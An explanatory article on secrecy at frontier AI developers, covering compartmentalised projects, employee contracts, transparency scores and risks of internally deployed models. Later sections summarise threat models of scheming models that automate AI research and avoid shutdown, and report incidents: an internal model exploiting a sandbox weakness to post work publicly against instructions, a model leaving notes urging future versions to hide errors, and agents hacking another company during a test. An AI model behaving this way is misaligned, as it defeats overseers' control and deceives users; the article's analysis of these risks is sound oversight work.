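# Closed AI development teams: secrecy, staff transfers and researchers who think the work is too dangerous

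## What is a closed AI development team?

A closed AI development team is a group that builds AI systems and withholds its methods, its results or even its existence from outsiders, and often from most of its own colleagues. Teams like this do much of the work at frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train some of the most capable AI systems. The best-known are the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google.

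First-hand accounts of working on a closed AI development team are scarce. One is *Reflections on OpenAI*, a mostly fond essay by an engineer who joined the company in May 2024 and left about a year later. He recalls regularly reading news about OpenAI in the press before anyone had announced it to staff. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, though he doesn't specify whether "anyone" includes colleagues. The company communicated through the chat program Slack, using several workspaces with different permissions, and guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely.

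He was one employee on a product team, and he found the company loosely run in other ways. Three or four prototypes of the same coding tool existed at once, and when his team asked for help, two ChatGPT engineers arrived the next day. Staff on some research projects seem to have faced tighter restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which cites unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, OpenAI put its o1 model under "tenting", meaning that only approved staff could see or discuss the project. One of those people said that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that access had since become more finely graded. Tenting is a form of compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge of a project so that each person learns only what their own task requires.

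### Two meanings of "black box"

People call AI a black box for two unrelated reasons, and it's easy to slide from one to the other.

One reason is that nobody fully understands how the models work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that a modern model gets most of its intelligence from training a predictor on a very large body of data, a simple and "less interpretable" process. Nobody designs the parts one by one. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and an engineer who can read every weight may still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

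The other reason is that the people who built the model won't let others look. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book on OpenAI, has this in mind in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, her interview with Brodsky, which ends with a warning about a powerful and unaccountable "proprietary black box". A closed team is a black box in this sense, because somebody knows how much computing power the company used and which tests the model failed but doesn't tell outsiders.

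A rough way to tell secrecy from ignorance is to ask whether full access to the company's files would settle the question. Sometimes the files would give only part of the answer. Hao argues that even OpenAI doesn't always know what is in its training data, because there is too much to audit by hand. Publishing a dataset doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it, either. Brodsky recounts how Stanford researchers found thousands of instances of verified or suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public image dataset, years after it began to circulate. The researchers could find this material because the dataset was public.

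The lack of understanding also makes secrecy matter more. If nobody can identify a danger by inspecting a model's weights, the evidence has to come from testing the model and observing it in use, and a closed team controls access to both.

### How a frontier system gets made

Developers say little about which staff have access at each stage of the work, so outsiders have to infer some of this from what former employees and reporters describe.

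Research is the first stage, and most ideas start as small experiments in which someone changes the learning algorithm or the mix of training data and checks whether a small model improves. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer's account, reports that researchers there were described as "mini-executives", each pursuing their own idea. At this point, only the researcher, some close colleagues and a research manager know about a result. The manager's job is largely to connect findings from separate efforts. These findings are very easy to leak because a person can remember a good idea and repeat it elsewhere.

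Promising ideas then go into a large training run. Most of the run is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This is mostly heavy engineering. Brodsky describes splitting the model across tens of thousands of graphics chips and saving it regularly so that a crash doesn't wipe out the work. An engineer can keep the run going without knowing the reasons behind the recipe. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, which *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) explains as trial and error with rewards for passing tests. The team needs to guard the final weights separately from the recipe, because anyone who copies them has the model.

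Other people test the model, including the safety team, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own systems. They learn what the model can do and how it misbehaves, but not necessarily how their colleagues made it. Some developers also let outside evaluators test a model before release.

Next, the company may use the system itself, which is called internal deployment whether or not the company later releases it. Far more employees then know that the model exists, but the public may not. OpenAI staff were using internal coding tools "to great effect" in February 2025, before the company had begun building Codex, the coding product it later launched. Mills, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

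If the developer releases the model, outsiders can get its answers through an app or a paid API, and the developer usually publishes a document of test results. A few developers, such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have also released model weights. More people learn that a system exists at every stage, but the number who know how to build it may hardly grow.

### Secret from whom?

A developer can keep a fact from rivals, the public, governments or its own staff, and a good reason to keep it from one of these groups may be a poor reason to keep it from another.

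Some of the secrecy is aimed at rivals. Brodsky reports that OpenAI defended its silence on technical details by saying that disclosure would give away its competitive advantage. SiliconANGLE adds that OpenAI sped up its security measures after DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output, a technique called distillation. Keeping information from colleagues guards against an employee or an intruder taking code, methods or weights, but it wouldn't have prevented distillation, which only needs the answers that the public product gives to anyone who asks.

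Informing the public is harder, because a company can't do it without also informing its rivals. Pachocki acknowledges this drawback when he publishes some of OpenAI's internal measurements.

A company that keeps its work from the public can still brief government officials in confidence. Revanur (2024), in *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy*, complained that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had reportedly not let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their latest models before deployment, despite having publicly promised to. Her complaint is about the spring of 2024, so it doesn't show what governments see now. When a state runs the project itself, it controls access through security clearances, which permit a person to see classified information.

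Keeping colleagues out of a project means fewer people could leak its details, but according to SiliconANGLE, tenting also slows development and makes it harder for teams to work together. If the safety team is left out, the staff who are supposed to look for dangers must first ask for permission. The commercial argument for keeping secrets from colleagues, or from a regulator that can keep a confidence, seems much weaker than the argument for keeping them from rivals.

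### What employees sign

Employers rely heavily on contracts to keep a team closed. A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal their employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the employer, even using facts that are already public.

Vested equity, meaning company shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned, often gives these terms their force. Revanur writes that OpenAI's old exit papers included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and a non-disclosure agreement that stopped people from revealing it. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing all of their vested equity. Revanur runs a youth campaign on AI and was writing an opinion piece, but the main claim isn't in much doubt, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly in May 2024 that the company was removing the language.

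Most American staff also work under at-will employment, which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Retaliation is punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing, demoting or isolating them. A whistleblower dismissed from an at-will job has a remedy only if a specific law or contract covers their case.

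### How publication narrowed

AI research used to be fairly open. According to Brodsky, academic and corporate labs in the early 2010s shared their training data and described how they had prepared it, so others could repeat the work.

OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a continuation of this. Its founding announcement, in December 2015, described a non-profit free from financial obligations that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish "whether as papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, on the same day. That copy includes the hope of distributing AI as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website has no "safely". The founders may therefore have had a reservation about safety from the start. Both versions encourage researchers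 to publish but do not require it.

OpenAI acted on a reservation of that kind in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that generates text. It released only a small version at first, saying it was worried about malicious uses of the full one. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights, that November.

Brodsky also dates OpenAI's turn away from openness to early 2019, and he gives two causes for the wider change: commercial competition, and datasets so large that documenting them properly had become impractical. (He writes for IBM, which sells competing models, so he isn't a disinterested witness.)

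In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that included many test results but left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. This was a different kind of withholding from that of GPT-2, when the company described its method but held back the model for nine months. Anyone willing to pay could use GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI could find out how the company had made it.

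### How much developers disclose in 2026

The most systematic measure of openness is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their main model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The decline partly reflects changes in how the index was compiled. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also added companies that it hadn't scored before. Scores were high in 2024 in large part because of a new procedure, in which companies filed reports containing facts they had never published. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points,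 Google 6 and Anthropic 5, and Meta's score halved.

Training data and training compute are among the topics companies disclose least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish none of the key information about their environmental impact. Companies tend to publish the results of safety and capability tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The engineer from OpenAI makes a similar complaint, writing that most of the safety research there goes unpublished.

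Releasing the weights doesn't fix this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their models in the index, and they averaged 30. IBM came top with 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google landed in the middle, so AlgeriaTech's title *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* isn't quite right. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index is also ageing, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer systems have since replaced.

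Since 1 January 2026, however, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post summaries of the data used to train generative AI systems that they offer in the state. AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published something under the law. A summary gives much less information than the data itself, but more than the GPT-4 report did.

The other is Pachocki's essay of November 2026, in which OpenAI published its pretraining progress, measured in log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a text that the model hasn't trained on, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the scores on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone.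 If these are natural logarithms, uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of choosing between about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1.

Frontier developers normally treat such numbers as trade secrets, and the Hindustan Times found no equivalent figures from other companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, thanked OpenAI for sharing the information and added "More than Anthropic did!" Outsiders can use the scores to judge roughly how good OpenAI's base models have become, but not to learn how the models were made. They also can't check the scores without access to the models and to the private code that OpenAI used as the test.

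## How do companies keep projects secret from their own staff?

Contracts only let frontier developers punish staff after a leak, so developers also try to prevent leaks by limiting what their staff know.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI developed it under the codename Strawberry and released it in September 2024. Almost everything public about how the company guarded it comes from one *Financial Times* article from July 2025, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI. Several outlets published summaries of that article with slightly different details, but these don't independently confirm it.

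### How the controls work

A tent begins with a list of the staff whom OpenAI has "read in", in the phrase that City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports. Even senior staff can't see into projects they aren't on. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the rule applied to conversation in shared parts of the office, where anyone without clearance for o1 had to keep quiet about it. (A colleague at the next desk could presumably still tell that something was going on.)

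OpenAI originally gave staff either full access to a project or none. It has since relaxed this rule, so an engineer might get the code for one component without the test results. This probably hinders collaboration less, but somebody has to decide what each person needs, and it's hard to know in advance which facts will matter to whom.

Companies also use permissions on code and chat to limit who can see ordinary work. OpenAI restricted some of its Slack workspaces, but *Reflections on OpenAI*, by the engineer Calvin French-Owen, also describes a "giant monorepo", a single store holding the code for many projects. A company can therefore tightly restrict access to one project while leaving most of its other code open to any engineer.

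OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. The scanners stop someone with a borrowed or stolen badge, but not an employee who is authorized to enter.

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI has air-gapped parts of its infrastructure, or physically disconnected them from outside networks. Other internal systems are "deny-by-default", so they can't connect to the internet without approval. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the purpose is to protect model weights. Restricting connections helps because the weights are a very large file, which a thief who gets into the network still has to get out. It does much less to protect ideas, which people can remember.

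Some controls apply to the employees themselves. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* mentions stricter vetting of OpenAI's staff. According to The Decoder, employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly have to surrender their passports and can't travel freely abroad.

### How OpenAI's rules changed in 2026

A Reuters story from November 2026, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, describes looser secrecy at OpenAI than the 2025 accounts do. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories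 with strict access controls, and that its monorepo, the main shared code repository, doesn't contain model weights. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI restricted access to a few projects but left a lot of useful material outside those restrictions.

Wide access inside the company also helps intruders, because someone who takes over an employee's account can see whatever the employee can. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. In 2023, another intruder took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI said that this person had reached only channels open to the whole company. If so, the details were exposed because staff had discussed GPT-4 in those channels when they should have used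 restricted ones.

The monorepo's size may once have protected it, because few attackers would have had the patience to read it. AI agents can now search that much material quickly. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who, according to a court filing, had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is an allegation, but a list of approved staff would not prevent that kind of recording.

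In 2026, OpenAI seems to have responded more by strengthening its systems than by shortening its access lists. One source told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. It had not yet disclosed the recording device, but the Hacktron break-in had happened that summer, and OpenAI's agents had also hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people said it hadn't done so before, even though researchers often modified the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where they stress-test models. In early November, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint", and Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the post, which offers outside researchers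 up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that any AI company will go far enough on security. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

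### Anthropic, Meta and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic's published plans resemble what sources describe at OpenAI. NBC LA's *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* lists "multiple clearance levels" for staff, role-based permissions, and training on insider risk. It presented these as new in March 2025, but a corrected version, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, reports that measures such as the sweeps came from an October 2024 policy. Anthropic confirmed that it had set up the risk council and in-house security team it had promised, but the corrected article doesn't report whether the clearance levels were in use.

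Two incidents in 2026 tested Anthropic's controls. In April, Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relates, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and shared it with colleagues. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from a breach at another supplier. A list of approved staff is evidently not much use if a contractor can get in by guessing a name. Then, in late October, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson described the data only as business contacts and basic account records. (Cathedral is also OpenAI's partner for the new security sprint.)

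At the same time, Anthropic is giving desks, company hardware and access to internal development systems to six outsiders from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*. They still can't see the model architecture.

Meta uses physical separation. When it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, staff needed a badge with special privileges and had to pass two layers of security to get in, according to Huang's *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Members of TBD Lab, a smaller unit within the organisation, don't appear on the company's internal organisation chart, according to Reportify's *Mark Zuckerberg's Costly AI Talent Hunt Sparks Backlash*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, a first-hand account in Sources, describes a couple of dozen TBD Lab researchers working beside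 the desk of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg told the journalist that he wanted the smallest group "who can fit the whole thing in their heads at once". That reason concerns coordination and would apply even if Meta had no need for secrecy.

Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, seems to apply secrecy to the whole company rather than to a single project. It had about 20 employees in early 2025 and discouraged them from naming it on LinkedIn, according to Israel Hayom (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks wireless signals. CTech found no sign outside the Tel Aviv office but also reported that many staff worked from home, which seems inconsistent with such strict control of phones. These reports and xAI's very low score on the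 2025 transparency index concern what outsiders can see, so they don't show how freely colleagues talk to each other.

### Google DeepMind's limits on publishing

The best-documented restriction at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is on what its researchers may publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had tightened its internal review, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* reports that researchers also need approval from several layers of reviewers, and that insiders claimed publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible.

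Protecting trade secrets doesn't obviously explain why DeepMind reportedly held back two of its papers. In one, Google's Gemini model performed worse than GPT-4. The other analysed security weaknesses in OpenAI's product, and reviewers reportedly worried that publishing it would look like retaliation. DeepMind replied that it publishes work on vulnerabilities under a policy of responsible disclosure, which gives the affected company time to fix the problem first, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers. The reply is reasonable for the security paper but doesn't address the Gemini one. Managers can use a review process meant to protect trade secrets to hold back papers that would embarrass the company.

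ZDNet Korea reports that some researchers also left DeepMind over the rules. Nolan cites estimates from the data firm Zeki that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Publication rules are at most one cause of the decline. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' offers of cash and shares, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race.

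### Why companies do it

Preventing theft is the strongest reason to keep projects secret from staff. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI documents on behalf of China. He was an insider, so a better firewall alone wouldn't have stopped him, but narrower access might have left him with less to steal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

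The risk of copying by rivals is a weaker reason for secrecy between colleagues, because tents don't stop distillation. Still, one person close to OpenAI's security team told the Financial Times that the DeepSeek episode made the company "much more rigorous", though OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific incident. Tenting does help protect ideas that rivals could reproduce once they heard about them, such as o1's training method.

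French-Owen gives a more mundane reason for OpenAI's secrecy, which is that the company is under scrutiny, including from strangers who run bots to look for signs of new features. Leaking a new feature may spoil a launch without endangering anyone.

Finally, some methods might be dangerous no matter who uses them, and a developer could reasonably want few people to know them. OpenAI stated this worry about GPT-2, and DeepMind's disclosure policy reflects a mild form of it. None of the accounts of the o1 tent gives this danger as the reason for keeping that project from colleagues.

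### What it costs

Besides slowing collaboration, tenting probably leads teams to duplicate more work, since a team can't check whether a hidden project has already solved its problem. But teams also duplicate work that isn't hidden. French-Owen saw about half a dozen code libraries for the same few jobs in a repository that any engineer could search. He also describes competing prototypes of Codex, which he attributes to a bottom-up culture in which people start things without asking permission.

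Secrecy may also breed suspicion. City AM notes that much of Silicon Valley's technical staff is of Asian descent, and that fear of espionage has come with concerns about xenophobia in trusted roles. Strict rules can also make people nervous about ordinary discussion. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI cited its policies on sensitive information when it dismissed the three in autumn 2026. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

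The most serious worry is that a hidden project gets weaker review and that the safety team hears about it late. This is mostly an inference from how tents work. The published accounts of o1 don't mention any safety researcher who found out too late, or how many safety staff were on the list.

### An invented example

Suppose that 5% of a company's researchers would recognise a particular hazard if they saw the work. Each member of a randomly chosen team then has a 95% chance of missing it, so the chance that all *n* members miss it is 0.95^*n*. This is about 13% for a team of 40 and about 60% for a team of 10.

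Adding people to the team improves review but also makes a leak more likely. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking (also an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for the team of 10 and 33% for the team of 40.

The company can reduce the chance of missing a hazard, with little extra risk of a leak, by choosing whom to add. Suppose the team of 10 adds one safety researcher who has an even chance of spotting the hazard. The chance that everyone misses it halves, from 60% to 30%, and the chance of a leak barely rises. The company would have to add 13 or 14 randomly chosen colleagues to get the same improvement. On these numbers, the need for secrecy is a decent argument for keeping the list short but a poor argument for excluding the safety team.

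In practice, managers pick people who know the method rather than choosing at random. These specialists might be better than average at seeing how it could go wrong, but they might also share a blind spot, having trained together or joined because they already believed in the idea. Suppose half of all teams come from a speciality in which 10% would recognise the hazard, and half from one in which nobody would. The average rate of recognition is still 5%, but the chance that a team of 40 contains nobody who'd recognise the hazard rises from 13% under random selection to about 51%, because a team drawn from the second speciality would miss it whatever its size.

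The calculation also assumes that everyone on the list looks at the relevant work, and whoever recognises the hazard speaks up and is listened to. Hundreds of engineers could read OpenAI's monorepo, but they were not necessarily all reviewing it.

### What insiders learn

Buck Shlegeris and Anders argue in *How useful is the information you get* that working at a frontier developer gives someone less of an advantage than one might expect. Shlegeris, a well-connected safety researcher outside the companies, guesses that seeing public news and gossip about two and a half months early would be as useful to him as an insider's private knowledge. He reports that the company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but this was an informal poll, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. The gap must be larger for a reader without his contacts.

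Insiders mainly learn about their own company's safety work: how it trains a model to behave, which problems come up and how it handles them. For example, they know much more than outsiders about character training, which shapes a model's personality. They also see how their colleagues react to bad news. Some insiders told Buck that this knowledge moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI, while others said it made little difference.

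Staff don't learn everything, because companies compartmentalise information. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway between that of a researcher like Buck and that of the company's chief executive. Staff learn what happens inside rival companies only through gossip. OpenAI was secretive at first about the training method behind o1, and Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the method.

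For the things that matter most, the delay can also be much longer than the average of two and a half months. By Buck and Anders's count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and during that time an employee who hadn't been let in on the project may have known little more about the method than a well-informed outsider did. Buck and Anders think that competition now pushes companies to release models sooner, but that secrecy could return if one company pulled far ahead.

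Sometimes the decision comes from outside the company, and staff are as puzzled as everyone else. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, according to a story carried on the Sherwood News page *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* reports that nearly a week later, many staff still didn't know the reason, and managers had changed their explanation several times.

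## Why are powerful systems kept inside the company, and what can outsiders learn about them?

A company can hide a project from its own staff, but it can also let much of its staff use a model that people outside have never heard of. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 running internally for six months before the public could use it. The report was published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

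A developer might hold a model back for several, often overlapping, reasons. The model may be more valuable for research than as a product, because a system that writes code and runs experiments speeds up work on its own successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the average productivity gain among staff using its Mythos Preview model at a factor of four. If that figure rests on employees' own estimates, it deserves some caution. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, and objected to its sample size and framing. METR also cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

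Holding a model back also protects the company's lead. Rivals can't query the model to distil it, and they may not know how far ahead the company is.

Developers sometimes keep a system inside the company because they have doubts about its safety. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024. In the meantime, it used the prototype for safety research.

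There is less evidence that cost keeps systems inside the company. Stix and colleagues quote an estimate that a single GPT-4 query cost a few cents, so serving customers was cheap once OpenAI had paid for the training. But chips are limited, and a company could reasonably decide that its own researchers have a better use for them.

### Apollo's argument

Citing these incentives, Stix and colleagues warned in April 2025 that the strongest systems would appear first inside the companies, which would have growing reasons to keep them there. They said those systems might run with fewer safeguards than public ones, so serious dangers could develop without outsiders noticing. Some of these predictions can now be checked against events.

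The claim that the strongest systems appear inside companies first has held up well. Stix and colleagues had only a handful of examples, such as an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. By 2026 the evidence was better. Anthropic wrote that its staff had widely used Mythos during the later stages of the model's development, and Mills's sources describe further unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

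The prediction that developers would taper off their public releases has done less well. The reasoning was that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, whoever is ahead can use it to get further ahead, and the income from selling access will look small by comparison. A company in that position would stop selling its best model and go quiet about its progress. The best-known restriction of 2026, on Mythos, doesn't fit this very neatly. Anthropic published the model's test results before releasing it, including a large jump in its hacking ability, so safety doubts explain the restriction at least as well as a wish to starve rivals. Companies that hope to go public at trillion-dollar valuations also need something to sell. (Safe Superintelligence, which plans only one product, a safe superintelligence, is a better fit.)

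Apollo's third claim is about how an internal system differs from the public version. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Employees may have a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The internal model may also be able to read the company's code, change it and run it with a lot of computing power. An employee who can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request, could redirect the whole system.

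Stix and colleagues admitted that much of this was speculation, because companies disclosed so little. A year later, Charnock and colleagues could cite a few more facts. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Mythos before wide internal use, which isn't long to study a system that will be used throughout the company. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

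### Losing control of automated research

Apollo's first threat scenario begins with misalignment, where a model's goals differ from those its developers intended. This could happen because training rewards the wrong thing, or because good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. A misaligned model might then scheme, pursuing its goals covertly while appearing to behave well. Stix and colleagues also cite the hypothesis that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

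Suppose a developer uses this model for AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which takes over more of the research, and the cycle repeats. The models write code faster than people can read it, so people review a shrinking share. Progress might then speed up without outsiders seeing it, while governments base their plans on public models that are far behind. A scheming model could also use its role in the research to gain computing power and permissions.

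Companies are trying to build this loop, though without the scheming. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude". It also cites Altman's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A small version of the control problem has also occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model, to which it had restricted access, often kept looking for ways around the limits of its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post the results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which call for a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding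 a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its work publicly on GitHub.

Here an internal model doing AI research acted outside the limits its developer had set, which is close to what Apollo feared. But it doesn't look much like scheming, because the model had two conflicting instructions and left the result on a page where anyone could find it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a more worrying finding, also published by OpenAI. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. There may be many more such cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, showed a "loss of control". That is so far only an allegation. None of the incidents described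 here involves a model that gathered power from one generation to the next.

### Power that nobody notices

In the second scenario, a few people, perhaps only a company's leadership, have sole use of a system that can do the work of an enormous research staff, and they use it to accumulate economic or political power. This can happen even if the model behaves as intended. Nobody outside knows what the system can do, so nobody resists until democratic institutions have already been weakened.

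Stix and colleagues give a small example of how easily someone can make an AI system serve particular people's interests. In early 2025, an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seemingly confirmed a report that the system prompt for its Grok 3 model had at one point instructed the model to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to catch this because Grok was a public product, but they would have no such chance with a model that only executives use.

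The events of 2026 offer little evidence for or against this scenario, so the argument rests on plausibility rather than on actual cases. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because the worry is about power that outsiders fail to detect. It would be easier to find out how many people at each company can use its best model, and who they are.

### What Apollo recommended

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that one may catch what another misses:

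- Developers should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test a model for scheming before staff start to rely on it.
- They should write rules on who may use the model and for what, with tiers of access.
- A board should oversee decisions about internal deployment, and a separate team should enforce them.
- Developers should share test results and safety documents with cleared staff and government agencies before internal use begins.
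- They should prepare emergency plans with governments.

They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for the information. (Apollo tests models, so it would probably gain from more testing, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong.)

Developers have partly adopted some of these proposals. The Mythos stress test is a modest version of the first, and OpenAI has described a Safety Oversight team that reviews what its monitoring finds. The fourth proposal has advanced more through legislation than through voluntary action.

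### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill in the US Congress. They found three recurring gaps: it's often unclear whether the rules cover internal use, the checks suit products that change in discrete versions, and regulators depend on companies to tell them that a system exists.

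| Rules | Do they reach internal use? | When must the developer look again? | What do regulators get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, if the company puts a system into service for its own use | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's judgement | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Every quarter, plus changes that meet the developer's own criteria | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
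| RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | As in SB 53 | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| AIREA (bill) | Developers must cooperate, but the ban applies only to outside release | Before release | Code, data and model weights on request |

SB 53 and RAISE both call for a developer to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither defines the word, so a company can argue that its researchers are still only experimenting. The EU exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

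In one example of the timing problem, a company assesses a system in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and build it into more of their work. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company had no duty to report any of the changes if it judged each one too small to matter. The quarterly report contains only a summary and leaves out the test data.

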